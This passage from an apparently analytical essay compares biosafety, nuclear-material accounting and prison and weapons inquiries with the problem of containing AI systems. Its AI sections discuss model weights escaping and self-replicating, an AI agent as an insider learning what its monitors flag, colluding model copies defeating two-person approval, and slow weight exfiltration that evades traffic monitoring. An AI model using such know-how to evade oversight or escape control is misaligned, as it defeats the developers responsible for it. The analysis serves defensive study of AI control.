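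The American count is harder to turn into a rate because 190 of the 273 reports in 2024 came from organisations outside the programme's register, which listed 230 organisations at the end of that year. The unregistered organisations were mainly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that identified a select agent in a specimen after staff had already handled it, and they accounted for 876 of the 945 people offered care. In these cases, as in the Canadian reports of staff opening a culture on an ordinary bench, strong barriers were available, but staff did not know in time that they were handling a pathogen that required them.

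Mandatory reporting has gaps too. Tran and colleagues cannot rule out under-reporting, and the report of one incident from 2018 took 2,062 days to reach the agency. The US programme reports that no laboratory worker has died since 2003 from work with select agents in regulated laboratories, yet Blacksell and his co-authors list two fatal plague infections in the United States. Both records could be right, because the programme exempts some weakened strains and does not regulate every laboratory. No general federal law penalises biosafety failures outside that programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

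### How small risks accumulate

During a dispute over "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities, researchers began using such data to estimate the risk of a pandemic. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) responded to 22 virologists who wanted to make H7N9, a deadly bird flu, able to spread through the air between mammals. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one that may be both highly contagious and highly deadly and is not currently present in the human population. It objected that no international rules existed for deciding whether such projects should go ahead. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argued that, under optimistic assumptions about each laboratory, even a moderately sized research programme would put many lives at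 risk.

Their concern about the size of a programme rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that each laboratory has the same chance *p* of an infection in any year, and that infections are independent. As with escapes over many prisoner-years, the chance of no infection at all is then (1 − *p*)^(laboratories × years). The chance of at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(laboratories × years)

If *p* is 0.2 per cent a year, a round figure close to the Canadian rate, then fifty laboratories working for 10 years, or 500 laboratory-years, have a 0.998^500 chance of no infection. That is about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one infection is about 63 per cent. Given the margin of error in the Canadian rate, the chance of at least one infection could be anywhere between about 35 and 73 per cent.

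Each laboratory has only a 2 per cent chance of an infection over the same decade. Nearly every director could therefore see 10 years without one and reasonably conclude that the precautions were adequate, even though an infection somewhere in the group was more likely than not. Only someone who collects reports from all 50 laboratories would see the risk.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* makes the same point about research on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. Fourteen laboratories were doing this work in 2017. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year, the chance of at least one infection among them over a decade would be 24 per cent.

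Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used infection data from biosafety level 3 laboratories to estimate the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that reports their estimate, gives the possible toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Multiplying these ranges gives an expected toll of 200 deaths to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

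If 0.2 per cent of laboratories have an infection each year, their range implies that between one infection in 20 and one in two would start a pandemic. Over 500 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 5 and 39 per cent. The chance of at least one infection is higher, at 63 per cent, but a pandemic could do far more harm.

### Disputes over the estimates

The first problem with applying the 0.2 per cent figure to pandemic pathogens is that it comes mostly from other kinds of laboratory. In 2024, 93 per cent of Canadian licences were for Risk Group 2. A laboratory that handles modified influenza has stronger barriers and should have fewer infections, but the Canadian data cannot show how many fewer. Under 7 per cent of licences were for Risk Group 3, yet pathogens in that group were involved in 36 per cent of the year's exposures. Some of those exposures, however,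 happened in laboratories that did not expect to encounter such pathogens.

The American record looks more reassuring. Regulated US laboratories reported 11 infections between 2004 and 2010, but the select agent programme knows of no illness among the general public since 2003 from work in them. *Technology Advances, High-Risk Research, and a Safe Way Forward*, a commentary that opposes crude new regulation, cites the absence of laboratory-acquired disease and of serious breaches as evidence that modern US high-containment facilities are inherently safe. Given the 11 infections, the claim about disease is too strong for regulated laboratories as a whole, though the lack of known public illness gives the claim about serious breaches better support.

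When a record contains no events, the upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*, where *n* here is the number of organisation-years. If about 230 registered organisations had operated for 21 years, they would have built up some 4,800 organisation-years, and the upper bound would be about 0.06 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one public outbreak over 500 organisation-years would be 27 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, but the record cannot establish that. There is less evidence for the strictest laboratories, because only eight registered organisations had approval for biosafety level 4 work in 2024. Even if all eight had operated since 2003 without a public outbreak, the upper bound would be 1.8 per cent a year.

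Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had done gain-of-function work on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that such work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated the equivalent of one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

Precautions such as vaccinating staff could reduce the risk, but a figure as low as Fouchier's is credible only if the precautions fail independently and no mistake bypasses all of them. In 2015 the US military discovered that it had been sending out live anthrax after a procedure meant to kill the bacteria had failed. Staff believed the samples were dead, so this one failure left them with no apparent reason to take any of the later precautions. The chance that a safety calculation has overlooked such an error is much greater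 than one in 33 billion.

A different objection is that an infection may not lead to a pandemic, because doctors can isolate patients, trace their contacts and quarantine people who may be infected. Ten of the 11 people in the Beijing outbreak could in principle have spread SARS much further, yet the outbreak ended. None of the 12 American infections in the table spread. But most pathogens in the American reports spread poorly between people, so they are weak evidence about a virus that researchers have modified to spread through the air. Isolation and tracing also cannot begin until someone detects the escape. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite Merler's simulations of an escaped pandemic influenza virus, in which the chance of nobody detecting the escape was 5 to 15 per cent.

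Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed the research for the US National Institutes of Health, estimated the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in American laboratories at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles that range to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research takes place abroad. This gives an annual chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent worldwide. Over a century at those rates, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be between 1.6 and 55 per cent.

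That uncertainty remains, and the formula shows how much depends on measuring *p*, which few laboratories have studied directly. Two members of the consultancy called for basic research on the subject after completing their assessment, in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017).

### Accumulation and replication in AI systems

An AI developer adds a place where containment can fail whenever it stores model weights at another data centre or gives another team access to them. Suppose the weights are at 50 sites for 10 years, and the developer wants to keep the chance of any escape below 1 per cent. The annual risk at each site must then be no more than about one in 50,000. Proving this solely from a record without escapes would take about 150,000 site-years, so the developer would have to rely on the design of the barriers or hold the weights at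 fewer sites.

AI sites that run the same software, like agents on one platform, may also share a flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that such a flaw exists, and that each site's annual risk of an escape is 0.4 per cent with the flaw and zero without it. The average annual risk is still 0.2 per cent, and the expected number of escapes over 500 site-years is still one. The chance of at least one escape falls from 63 to 43 per cent, but any escapes are more likely to come in groups, so a keeper who plans only for isolated failures would be unprepared.

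After an AI system first escapes, its spread depends on *R*, the average number of further copies that each escaped copy produces before someone removes it. If *R* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and one escape leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies in total, including the first, or two copies when *R* = 0.5. If *R* is above 1, the number may keep growing until the system runs out of computers it can use. Epidemiologists apply the same reasoning to infections, and quarantine works by bringing *R* below 1.

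For AI, *R* would depend on how easily the system could obtain computing power and how quickly people could find and shut down its copies. Thieves who shared stolen weights would also raise *R*, even if the model did nothing to spread. Public health authorities had contact tracing and quarantine ready before the Beijing infections. An AI developer would need to make comparable arrangements with data centre operators before an escape, because software can copy itself much faster than a virus passes between people.

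## Known thefts of nuclear material and the limits of material accounting

Unlike an escaped pathogen, stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium leaves a shortfall in the stock that careful measurement should reveal. Yet some facilities have learned of a theft only after police seized the material elsewhere, so nobody can say with confidence how many thefts there have been.

### What the international database records

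The main international record is the *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. The IAEA set it up in 1995 so that governments could report nuclear and other radioactive material outside regulatory control. The reports cover thefts, smuggling, losses, improper disposal, discoveries of abandoned material and scams in which the goods are harmless.

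By the end of 2025 governments had reported 4,626 incidents since 1993. Nuclear Engineering International gives the IAEA's breakdown by intent:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Few of these incidents are relevant to bomb-making. Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine. The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, more than half of which happened during authorised transport. Over the past decade, that share was nearly 70 per cent, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred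 during transport* (2026).

Cases involving weapons material are much rarer. An IAEA factsheet (2019) lists 12 confirmed trafficking incidents involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium between 1993 and 2018. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material were of gram quantities, and the last seizure of a kilogram or more was in 1994.

Reporting to the IAEA is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older cases. The agency does not know how many illegal sales have succeeded. Some seized material appeared to be samples from larger unsecured stocks, so a seizure of a few grams may mean that much more is missing.

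Known cases probably make nuclear thieves look clumsier than they are. The IAEA describes most trafficking as opportunistic and poorly planned, and police often catch such traffickers while the traffickers are looking for a buyer. A thief who already had a buyer would be much less likely to appear in the agency's database.

### Insiders and the Podolsk theft

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders had committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, the thieves took bulk material, such as powder, and nobody noticed that it was missing. Bunn and Sagan concluded that insiders were probably responsible for those thefts too.

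That conclusion is plausible despite the gaps in the record. An outsider would usually have to break in, which would leave signs and be harder to hide than a theft by an employee. If outsiders had often stolen nuclear material, investigators should therefore know of some cases. However, a government might conceal an embarrassing break-in, and an outsider might leave no trace at a very poorly guarded store.

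The number of cases is also small, and a short run without an exception proves little, as with prisons that have no recorded escapes. Suppose investigators knew the circumstances of 10 thefts and insiders were involved in all 10. Outsiders working alone could still account for as many as 26 per cent of thefts, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance (0.74^10) that all 10 involved insiders. The share could be higher if the known cases were not typical.

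Fences and armed guards may also be the reason that no outsider appears among the known thieves, so the finding does not mean that sites could do without these defences. In 2012 three protesters reached the wall of a uranium store at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, without inside help.

One of the first well-documented thefts took place in 1992 at the Luch Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, who had worked there for many years, stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. He took it in amounts small enough to pass as normal processing losses, so the theft did not show up in the plant's records. Police found the uranium by chance.

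The uranium Smirnov stole contained about 1.35 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Smirnov took about a twentieth of the uranium threshold, but a plant that had missed one such theft had no particular reason to notice the next, and 19 thefts of that size would have exceeded it.

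### How material accounting works

James Lovett, a former IAEA official, compared material accounting to a bank audit in Physics and Society (1990). The plant operator prepares a statement showing where all the nuclear material went, and inspectors check that the statement is true. The operator prepares it in four steps:

1. Draw a boundary around part of the plant and measure the stock inside it.
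2. Measure everything that crosses the boundary during the period, including waste.
3. At the end of the period, measure the stock again.
4. Add the opening stock to the inputs, then subtract the outputs and the closing stock.

Inspectors call the result "material unaccounted for". For example, a plant might start the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, take in 8,000, send out 7,990 and finish with 95. The material unaccounted for is then 100 + 8,000 − 7,990 − 95, or 15 kilograms.

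A difference of 15 kilograms does not prove theft, because every measurement has some error, plutonium powder sticks to equipment, and some plutonium leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than these causes could explain.

### A plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year

Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, are the hardest case because they handle so much plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and draws up one balance a year, with an overall measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of that balance is 80 kilograms. Standard deviation is the usual measure of how far a result strays by chance.

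The inspectors first decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms, has a 5 per cent chance of going off when nothing is missing.

A theft of exactly 132 kilograms would set off that alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that the inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

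3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

Rounding the multiplier to 3.3 gives 264 kilograms. Either figure is about 33 times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation in 1990 for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. Lyman (2005) reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Miller also assumed an error of 1 per cent and arrived at 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. Miller may have assumed a slightly smaller throughput, since the formula gives his result for about 7,500 kilograms.

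The IAEA's working standard was no stricter. Lovett put it at 250 kilograms for a plant of this size, a figure based on what measurement techniques could achieve in the late 1960s. The agency declined to tighten it in the mid-1980s, arguing that this would penalise operators who adopted better methods. According to Lyman, the standard no longer appeared in the IAEA's revised criteria of 1991. He suspected that dropping it helped to conceal how little accounting could detect, although others saw the change as an attempt to raise standards.

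### Shortfalls at real plants

Lyman describes several plants where large amounts of plutonium went unaccounted for. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the shortfall had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck inside its equipment, but its instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 per cent. Even if all 69 kilograms were there, the measurement could be off by more than 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator eventually spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the shortfall was below 10 kilograms.

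In 2003 Japan disclosed a cumulative discrepancy of 206 kilograms at the nearby reprocessing plant. A few months later it attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to metal fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay, leaving 59 unexplained. Lyman questioned how anyone could calculate such exact figures from waste that is so hard to measure. There is no evidence that anyone stole plutonium in either case, but for years nobody could rule out theft from the accounts alone.

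Material accounting partly worked at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and the nuclear accounting staff noticed the discrepancy before the safety staff realised anything was wrong. But they noticed it eight months after the leak began, and confirming the cause took another month, which would have given a thief most of a year to dispose of the material.

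Much earlier, a report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had concluded that safeguards at the US government's reprocessing plants could not guarantee timely detection of a diversion. Even when a shortfall appears in the accounts, the operator has to decide whether to shut down an expensive plant over what is probably a measurement error. Resolving the discrepancy can take years, as Lyman's cases show.

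### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

Lovett accepted that a single annual balance was inadequate, but he thought the problem could be solved. He considered an error of 0.3 per cent achievable, which would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 75 kilograms. He also recommended near-real-time accounting, in which the operator estimates the stock every few days from the volume and concentration of the liquid in its storage tanks.

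Frequent balances help because each one covers less material. Suppose the same plant operates for 50 weeks and handles 160 kilograms a week. An error of 1 per cent is then 1.6 kilograms a week. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year is 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kilograms, compared with 80 for the annual balance. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent low every week, the errors add up to 80 kilograms over the year.

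This simple calculation leaves out the error in measuring the stock still inside the process. Lovett cited more detailed estimates that near-real-time accounting could detect a loss of 18 kilograms in a week or 24 kilograms over a year, and thought more accurate measurements could bring the figure down to 8 kilograms. But he considered the IAEA's safeguards at reprocessing plants ineffective at the time, and blamed politics more than technology.

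Slow theft of nuclear material is harder to detect than theft all at once. An analysis released by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that inspectors could meet their goals for detecting sudden diversions at plants handling up to about 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. To meet the goals for slow diversions, a plant of that size would need special design features, and plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms would need further capabilities. Masahiro Kikuchi, who directed a nuclear accounting centre in Tokyo, was mainly concerned with slow theft by insiders. In *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (2017), he argued that every site's accounting should include a timely statistical check for it.

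Nuclear Engineering International describes material accounting as the IAEA's basic method, with containment and surveillance as important complements. A camera can record someone entering a storage area, and a broken seal can show that someone has opened a container. Neither depends on weighing plutonium accurately, so both can expose a theft too small to stand out in the accounts.

Seals and exit monitors also have weaknesses. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in which testers defeated every type in ways the usual inspection did not detect, taking about five minutes on average. They also describe a security expert who carried a radioactive sample through a manufacturer's exit monitor five times and set it off only twice.

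Even a monitor that misses three passages out of five could be useful against slow theft. Taking less on each trip hides the theft from the accountants but requires more trips past the monitor. If each passage were an independent test, a thief making 10 trips would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through every time (0.6^10). But an insider can learn when it is safe to carry material out. At one Russian institute, everyone who worked there knew that staff switched off the more sensitive of two exit monitors every Thursday because fumes from the building next door set it off that day.

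### The two-person rule and staff screening

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles nuclear material or enters a store. Each must know enough about the work to recognise when the other is doing something wrong, so a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, and the site paired its staff at random, only one pair in a million would be two willing thieves. The true figure is probably higher, because thieves can seek each other out and the same threat or grievance can affect both members of a pair. In 2004 a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. The gang took hostages from both managers' families and left with £26 million.

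Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes, about 10 per cent of which involved several insiders working together. If nuclear thefts followed the same pattern, a perfectly enforced two-person rule would prevent at most about 90 per cent of them, and fewer if lone thieves responded by finding partners. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

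Nuclear custodians also screen staff before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. During the Cold War, the US armed forces removed thousands of people a year from nuclear weapons duty under such a programme, for reasons that included drug and alcohol abuse. Continued monitoring therefore identified many people who had passed the first check. The number of potential thieves who remained cannot be inferred from these removals, and most of the people removed had probably never considered stealing anything.

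Someone like Smirnov would be difficult to screen out, because he had been a trusted employee for years. Other people give plenty of warning, but nobody reports it. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants, where he could move unescorted outside the most sensitive areas. He told fellow workers to look out if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported him. He was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

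In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 per cent had worried colleagues or supervisors beforehand. The study covered only saboteurs, so this figure makes prediction look easier than it is. Suppose a site employs 10,000 people, one of whom is a saboteur, and 5 per cent of the innocent staff also worry their colleagues. A manager who investigated every report would have to clear about 500 innocent people while looking for the saboteur.

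### An AI agent as an insider

An AI agent that can read a developer's code, run programs and use internal accounts has authorised access, as a nuclear technician does. If the agent uses that access against the developer, or an outsider tricks it into doing so, the developer faces an insider threat. A barrier between the developer's network and the internet offers little protection when the agent has permission to send data across it.

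Access to security records is particularly dangerous. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. An AI agent that helps maintain a developer's monitoring system could similarly learn which of its actions attract attention.

An AI system is easier to screen than a technician in one respect, because a developer can put it through the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does. But good behaviour during testing may not continue afterwards. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie-detector tests while he was spying.

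The two-person rule works less well if both "people" are AI systems. Two copies of the same model are likely to share faults, so a flaw that leads one to make a harmful request may lead the other to approve it. In the earlier example, the chance of failure could stay close to one in 1,000 instead of falling to the intended one in a million. Requiring approval from a human, or from a model with different training, should make the two decisions more independent.

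An AI system that monitors other AI systems also needs monitoring. In a database of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 per cent of the thefts. Hiring more guards may therefore add potential thieves, and the same could be true of adding more copies of an untrustworthy monitor.

### Copying without a shortfall

Material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights by copying, because the original stays in place. A computer can check that the stored file is intact with almost no risk of error, but this accuracy does not help, since copying the file leaves it unchanged.

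A nuclear facility that fails to stop a theft at the exit can still discover the loss at its next inventory. Copying data leaves the original in place, so an AI developer has to rely on monitoring outgoing data and keeping reliable records of it. Those records need protection from the AI agents whose activity they cover, since the developer can't reconstruct missing entries from an inventory.

Slow theft is a problem for model weights as well. Suppose a model's weights occupy 2,000 gigabytes. A thief copying 10 gigabytes a day would need 200 days to take them all. If the site normally sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 50, the extra 10 would be hard to notice. An alarm with a daily false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would go off on about 15 of the 200 days, compared with 10 if there were no theft.

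Adding up the traffic over the whole period works much better, for the same reason that near-real-time accounting does. If the daily variations are independent, the standard deviation of the 200-day total is 50 × √200, or about 707 gigabytes. The stolen 2,000 gigabytes are 2.8 standard deviations, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the theft about 88 per cent of the time. If the thief took 5 gigabytes a day for 400 days, the chance would fall to about 64 per cent. These figures assume that the developer knows exactly how much traffic is normal. Normal traffic at a growing company changes from month to month, so the real chances would be lower.

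The test also produces a result only after the thief has the whole file. A developer that noticed the leak halfway through could still stop it, and half a set of weights is probably much less useful than a complete one. Limiting how much data can leave each day gives the developer more time. At 1 gigabyte a day, the copying would take about five and a half years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. This limit is practical for a machine that only stores weights, but much harder to impose on a system that serves millions of customers, because its ordinary answers could exceed 1 gigabyte a day.

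## Official inquiries into single failures

Official inquiries can show how a prisoner or a pathogen gets past several barriers in a row, because investigators question the staff and read the letters, logs and repair lists from before the failure. Counts of escapes, infections and thefts give some idea of how often custody fails, but little detail about how. The five cases here are two prison escapes, the release of a virus from a British laboratory site, an intrusion at an American uranium store, and a flight on which a bomber crew unknowingly carried six nuclear warheads.

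### A befriended employee at Clinton

Two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility in New York state on 6 June 2015. According to WSHU's *Report Finds Multiple Failings Led To 2015 Prison Break* (2016), Matt died in an encounter with state police during a three-week manhunt, and Sweat was shot and recaptured. The state's inspector general, Catherine Leahy Scott, questioned more than 170 witnesses and published her report a year after the escape.

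Several routine checks should have exposed the plan. Gate officers were supposed to search the bags of arriving staff, and other officers were supposed to search the cells and count the prisoners in their beds at night. According to Courthouse News, Scott found that the gate officers did not search the bags and that the cell searches and counts were cursory.

Joyce Mitchell, a civilian employee, carried in some of the tools. She had a romantic relationship with the two men, whom she met in the prison tailor shop, and promised to drive the getaway car, according to BTPM (2018). An officer also took Matt meat in which Mitchell had hidden tools, although the officer said he did not know they were there. Prison services use the term "conditioning" for the way prisoners gradually win over staff. It often starts with small favours, and each one makes the next harder to refuse, partly because the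 employee now has something to hide. The bag search was the barrier best suited to this danger, because it could have found the tools whether or not anyone suspected Mitchell.

Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell working in the tunnels under the prison, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts* (2016). The nightly counts were probably far from independent tests, since officers who had stopped counting properly on one night had presumably stopped on most of the others. If the tests had been independent, even a 5 per cent chance of finding his bed empty each night would have left only about a 1 per cent chance (0.95^85) of missing him on all 85. Officers discovered the escape at the count the morning after he left.

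In 2018 the inspector general reported that lapses had continued at Clinton despite the publicity, and that another civilian worker had begun an improper relationship with a prisoner in 2017.

### A warning at Whitemoor

Whitemoor prison, in Cambridgeshire, held some of the most dangerous Category A prisoners in the United Kingdom in a special secure unit, a prison within the prison. On 9 September 1994, five members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and an armed robber escaped from the unit with guns. Prison officers and police recaptured all six after a chase.

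*The Escape from Whitemoor Prison on Friday, 9 September 1994* (London Review of Books) reports that four of the seven officers on duty in the unit that evening were playing Scrabble. A fifth was reading a book and a sixth was listening to a prisoner's telephone call, which left one officer watching the camera screens.

The guns showed that searches had failed well before that evening. Police later found up to two pounds of Semtex explosive and three detonators among the belongings of the unit's prisoners. Mills (1994), in *Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings*, pointed out that the escapers had apparently not needed the explosive. The escape alone would therefore have made the searches look better than they were.

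A middle-ranking governor had also warned senior staff in a memo about the unit's security, after three cameras and £500 reached prisoners there. The Independent's *Cache of Semtex found inside jail* dates his memo to 9 August, a month before the escape. Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of constabulary who led the inquiry, found that staff ignored procedures so regularly that the escape could have happened on any day of the week. He blamed every level of the service, from officers to ministers.

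Clinton and Whitemoor both had rules that would have made the escapes much harder. Managers at either prison could have watched a shift and seen that staff were not following the rules. But Whitemoor's records are too incomplete to establish how often its governor visited the unit in the months before the escape, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Whitemoor Prison*.

### A leaking drain at Pirbright

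In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms in Surrey. The strain matched one in use at nearby Pirbright, where the government-funded Institute for Animal Health did research and a private company, Merial, made vaccine. They were the only two facilities in the country allowed to handle the live virus.

*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found no failure in the barriers against airborne escape. The laboratories kept air pressure lower inside than outside, passed outgoing air through two filters, and required staff to shower on leaving and stay away from livestock for several days afterwards.

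The protection for liquid waste was weaker. Each organisation treated its waste with disinfectant, then sent it through underground pipes to a shared plant, which held it in caustic soda for 24 hours. The plant was over 50 years old but generally worked. The pipes leading to it, however, had misaligned joints and tree roots growing through them, and their manholes did not seal.

At Pirbright, disinfection was incomplete and the drain pipe leaked. Either safeguard, had it worked, would have made up for the failure of the other. Merial had just grown two 6,000-litre batches of virus, and its site director thought that as much as a tenth of the virus might remain in the solid debris. That would be about 10 trillion infectious units. Spratt calculated that even if disinfectant destroyed 99.99 per cent of them, about a billion would enter the drain.

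The people responsible for the site each knew part of this. Merial's site director considered it very likely that live virus entered the pipe. The institute's biological safety officer did not know that, although he had spent four years trying to get money to replace the pipes. An official at the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which licensed the site, knew that live virus was probably reaching the drains and was worried about the state of the site. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reports that he was confident the treatment plant would deal with the virus. Defra accepted the danger as a "tacit risk" and never formally referred it upwards. Its yearly inspections did not include any equipment tests.

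A farmer noticed the first sign of disease on 29 July, when one of his animals seemed unwell. He called the authorities on 2 August, and the institute's own laboratory confirmed the disease the next day. By the end of September, eight farms were infected and officials had ordered the slaughter of 2,160 animals.

Nobody proved how the virus travelled. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) gives a leak from the drains as the likely source. According to the executive, heavy rain may have helped the virus out of the pipes, builders disturbed the soil, and lorries carried it past the first infected farm. Spratt agreed that this was the most likely route, but no sample showed virus in the effluent or the soil, and genetic tests could not establish whether the virus came from Merial or the institute.

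In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again, but the site had since repaired them and they contained it. Communication had not improved as much. The institute told Anderson that nobody had informed it that Merial had resumed making vaccine.

### Ignored alarms at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the wall of the building that held most of the country's highly enriched uranium. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

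The fence alarms worked immediately, but the guards did not respond properly. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke the rules by searching the area with a movable camera, and did not notice the intruders although they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering their entry point had been out of service for about six months. When guards heard hammering on the outside of the building, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often came at night without warning.

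The first officer arrived 20 minutes after the activists reached the building, according to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO. He did not notice them until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

False alarms were routine at Y-12, and a senior security official thought they had helped make the guards complacent. Suppose a site has 10 false alarms a night and one real intrusion every 10 years. Only about one alarm in 36,500 is real, so an officer who silences every alarm without looking will almost always be right. A more sensitive detector could make security worse if it also produced more false alarms, because guards would have even less reason to check each one.

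An AI developer that monitors many agents could have the same problem. If each of the 30,000 agents on a platform the size of Anthropic's set off one false alarm a month, staff would have to review about 1,000 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take more than 80 hours a day.

Managers at Y-12 received a daily list of broken security equipment, but nobody assessed how much protection remained when several items in one area were broken at the same time. They relied on "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look whenever a camera was broken. The official quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves, were favourable, and senior officials considered the site one of the better performers in the weapons complex. Two months before the break-in, a separate review that covered only the alarms found that they were highly likely to detect intruders,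 and they did detect the people who broke in.

### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. Six of the missiles contained nuclear warheads, but the crew believed that none did.

Staff at Minot had changed the plan and substituted one group of six missiles for another. They put the change in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews collected a group that nobody had prepared. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes four checks that should have caught the mistake:

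1. The crew that opened the store had to verify the status of every weapon inside before any other work began.
2. The convoy crew had to verify what each missile contained before towing it away.
3. The aircraft's crew chief had to verify the missiles again before accepting them.
4. The flight crew had to examine each missile before take-off.

The first crew did not check properly, and the other three did not follow the procedure. At Barksdale, a convoy crew followed it and found the warheads. By then, the warheads had been missing for more than 36 hours without anyone noticing, according to the chairman's statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). The Barksdale crew had no more reason than the others to expect warheads, so the check was adequate when a crew carried it out.

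Other safeguards had weakened over the years. Staff had once marked missiles that carried no warheads by putting placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but at Minot they had come to use only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to compare serial numbers and sign for bomber weapons at each handover, although it kept that rule for the warheads of its long-range missiles. To save time, crews had begun hooking up the trailer during the first check, which should take about 45 minutes. Inspectors had not detected these changes, and official panels had been reporting a general decline in attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade.

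### Why several barriers can fail together

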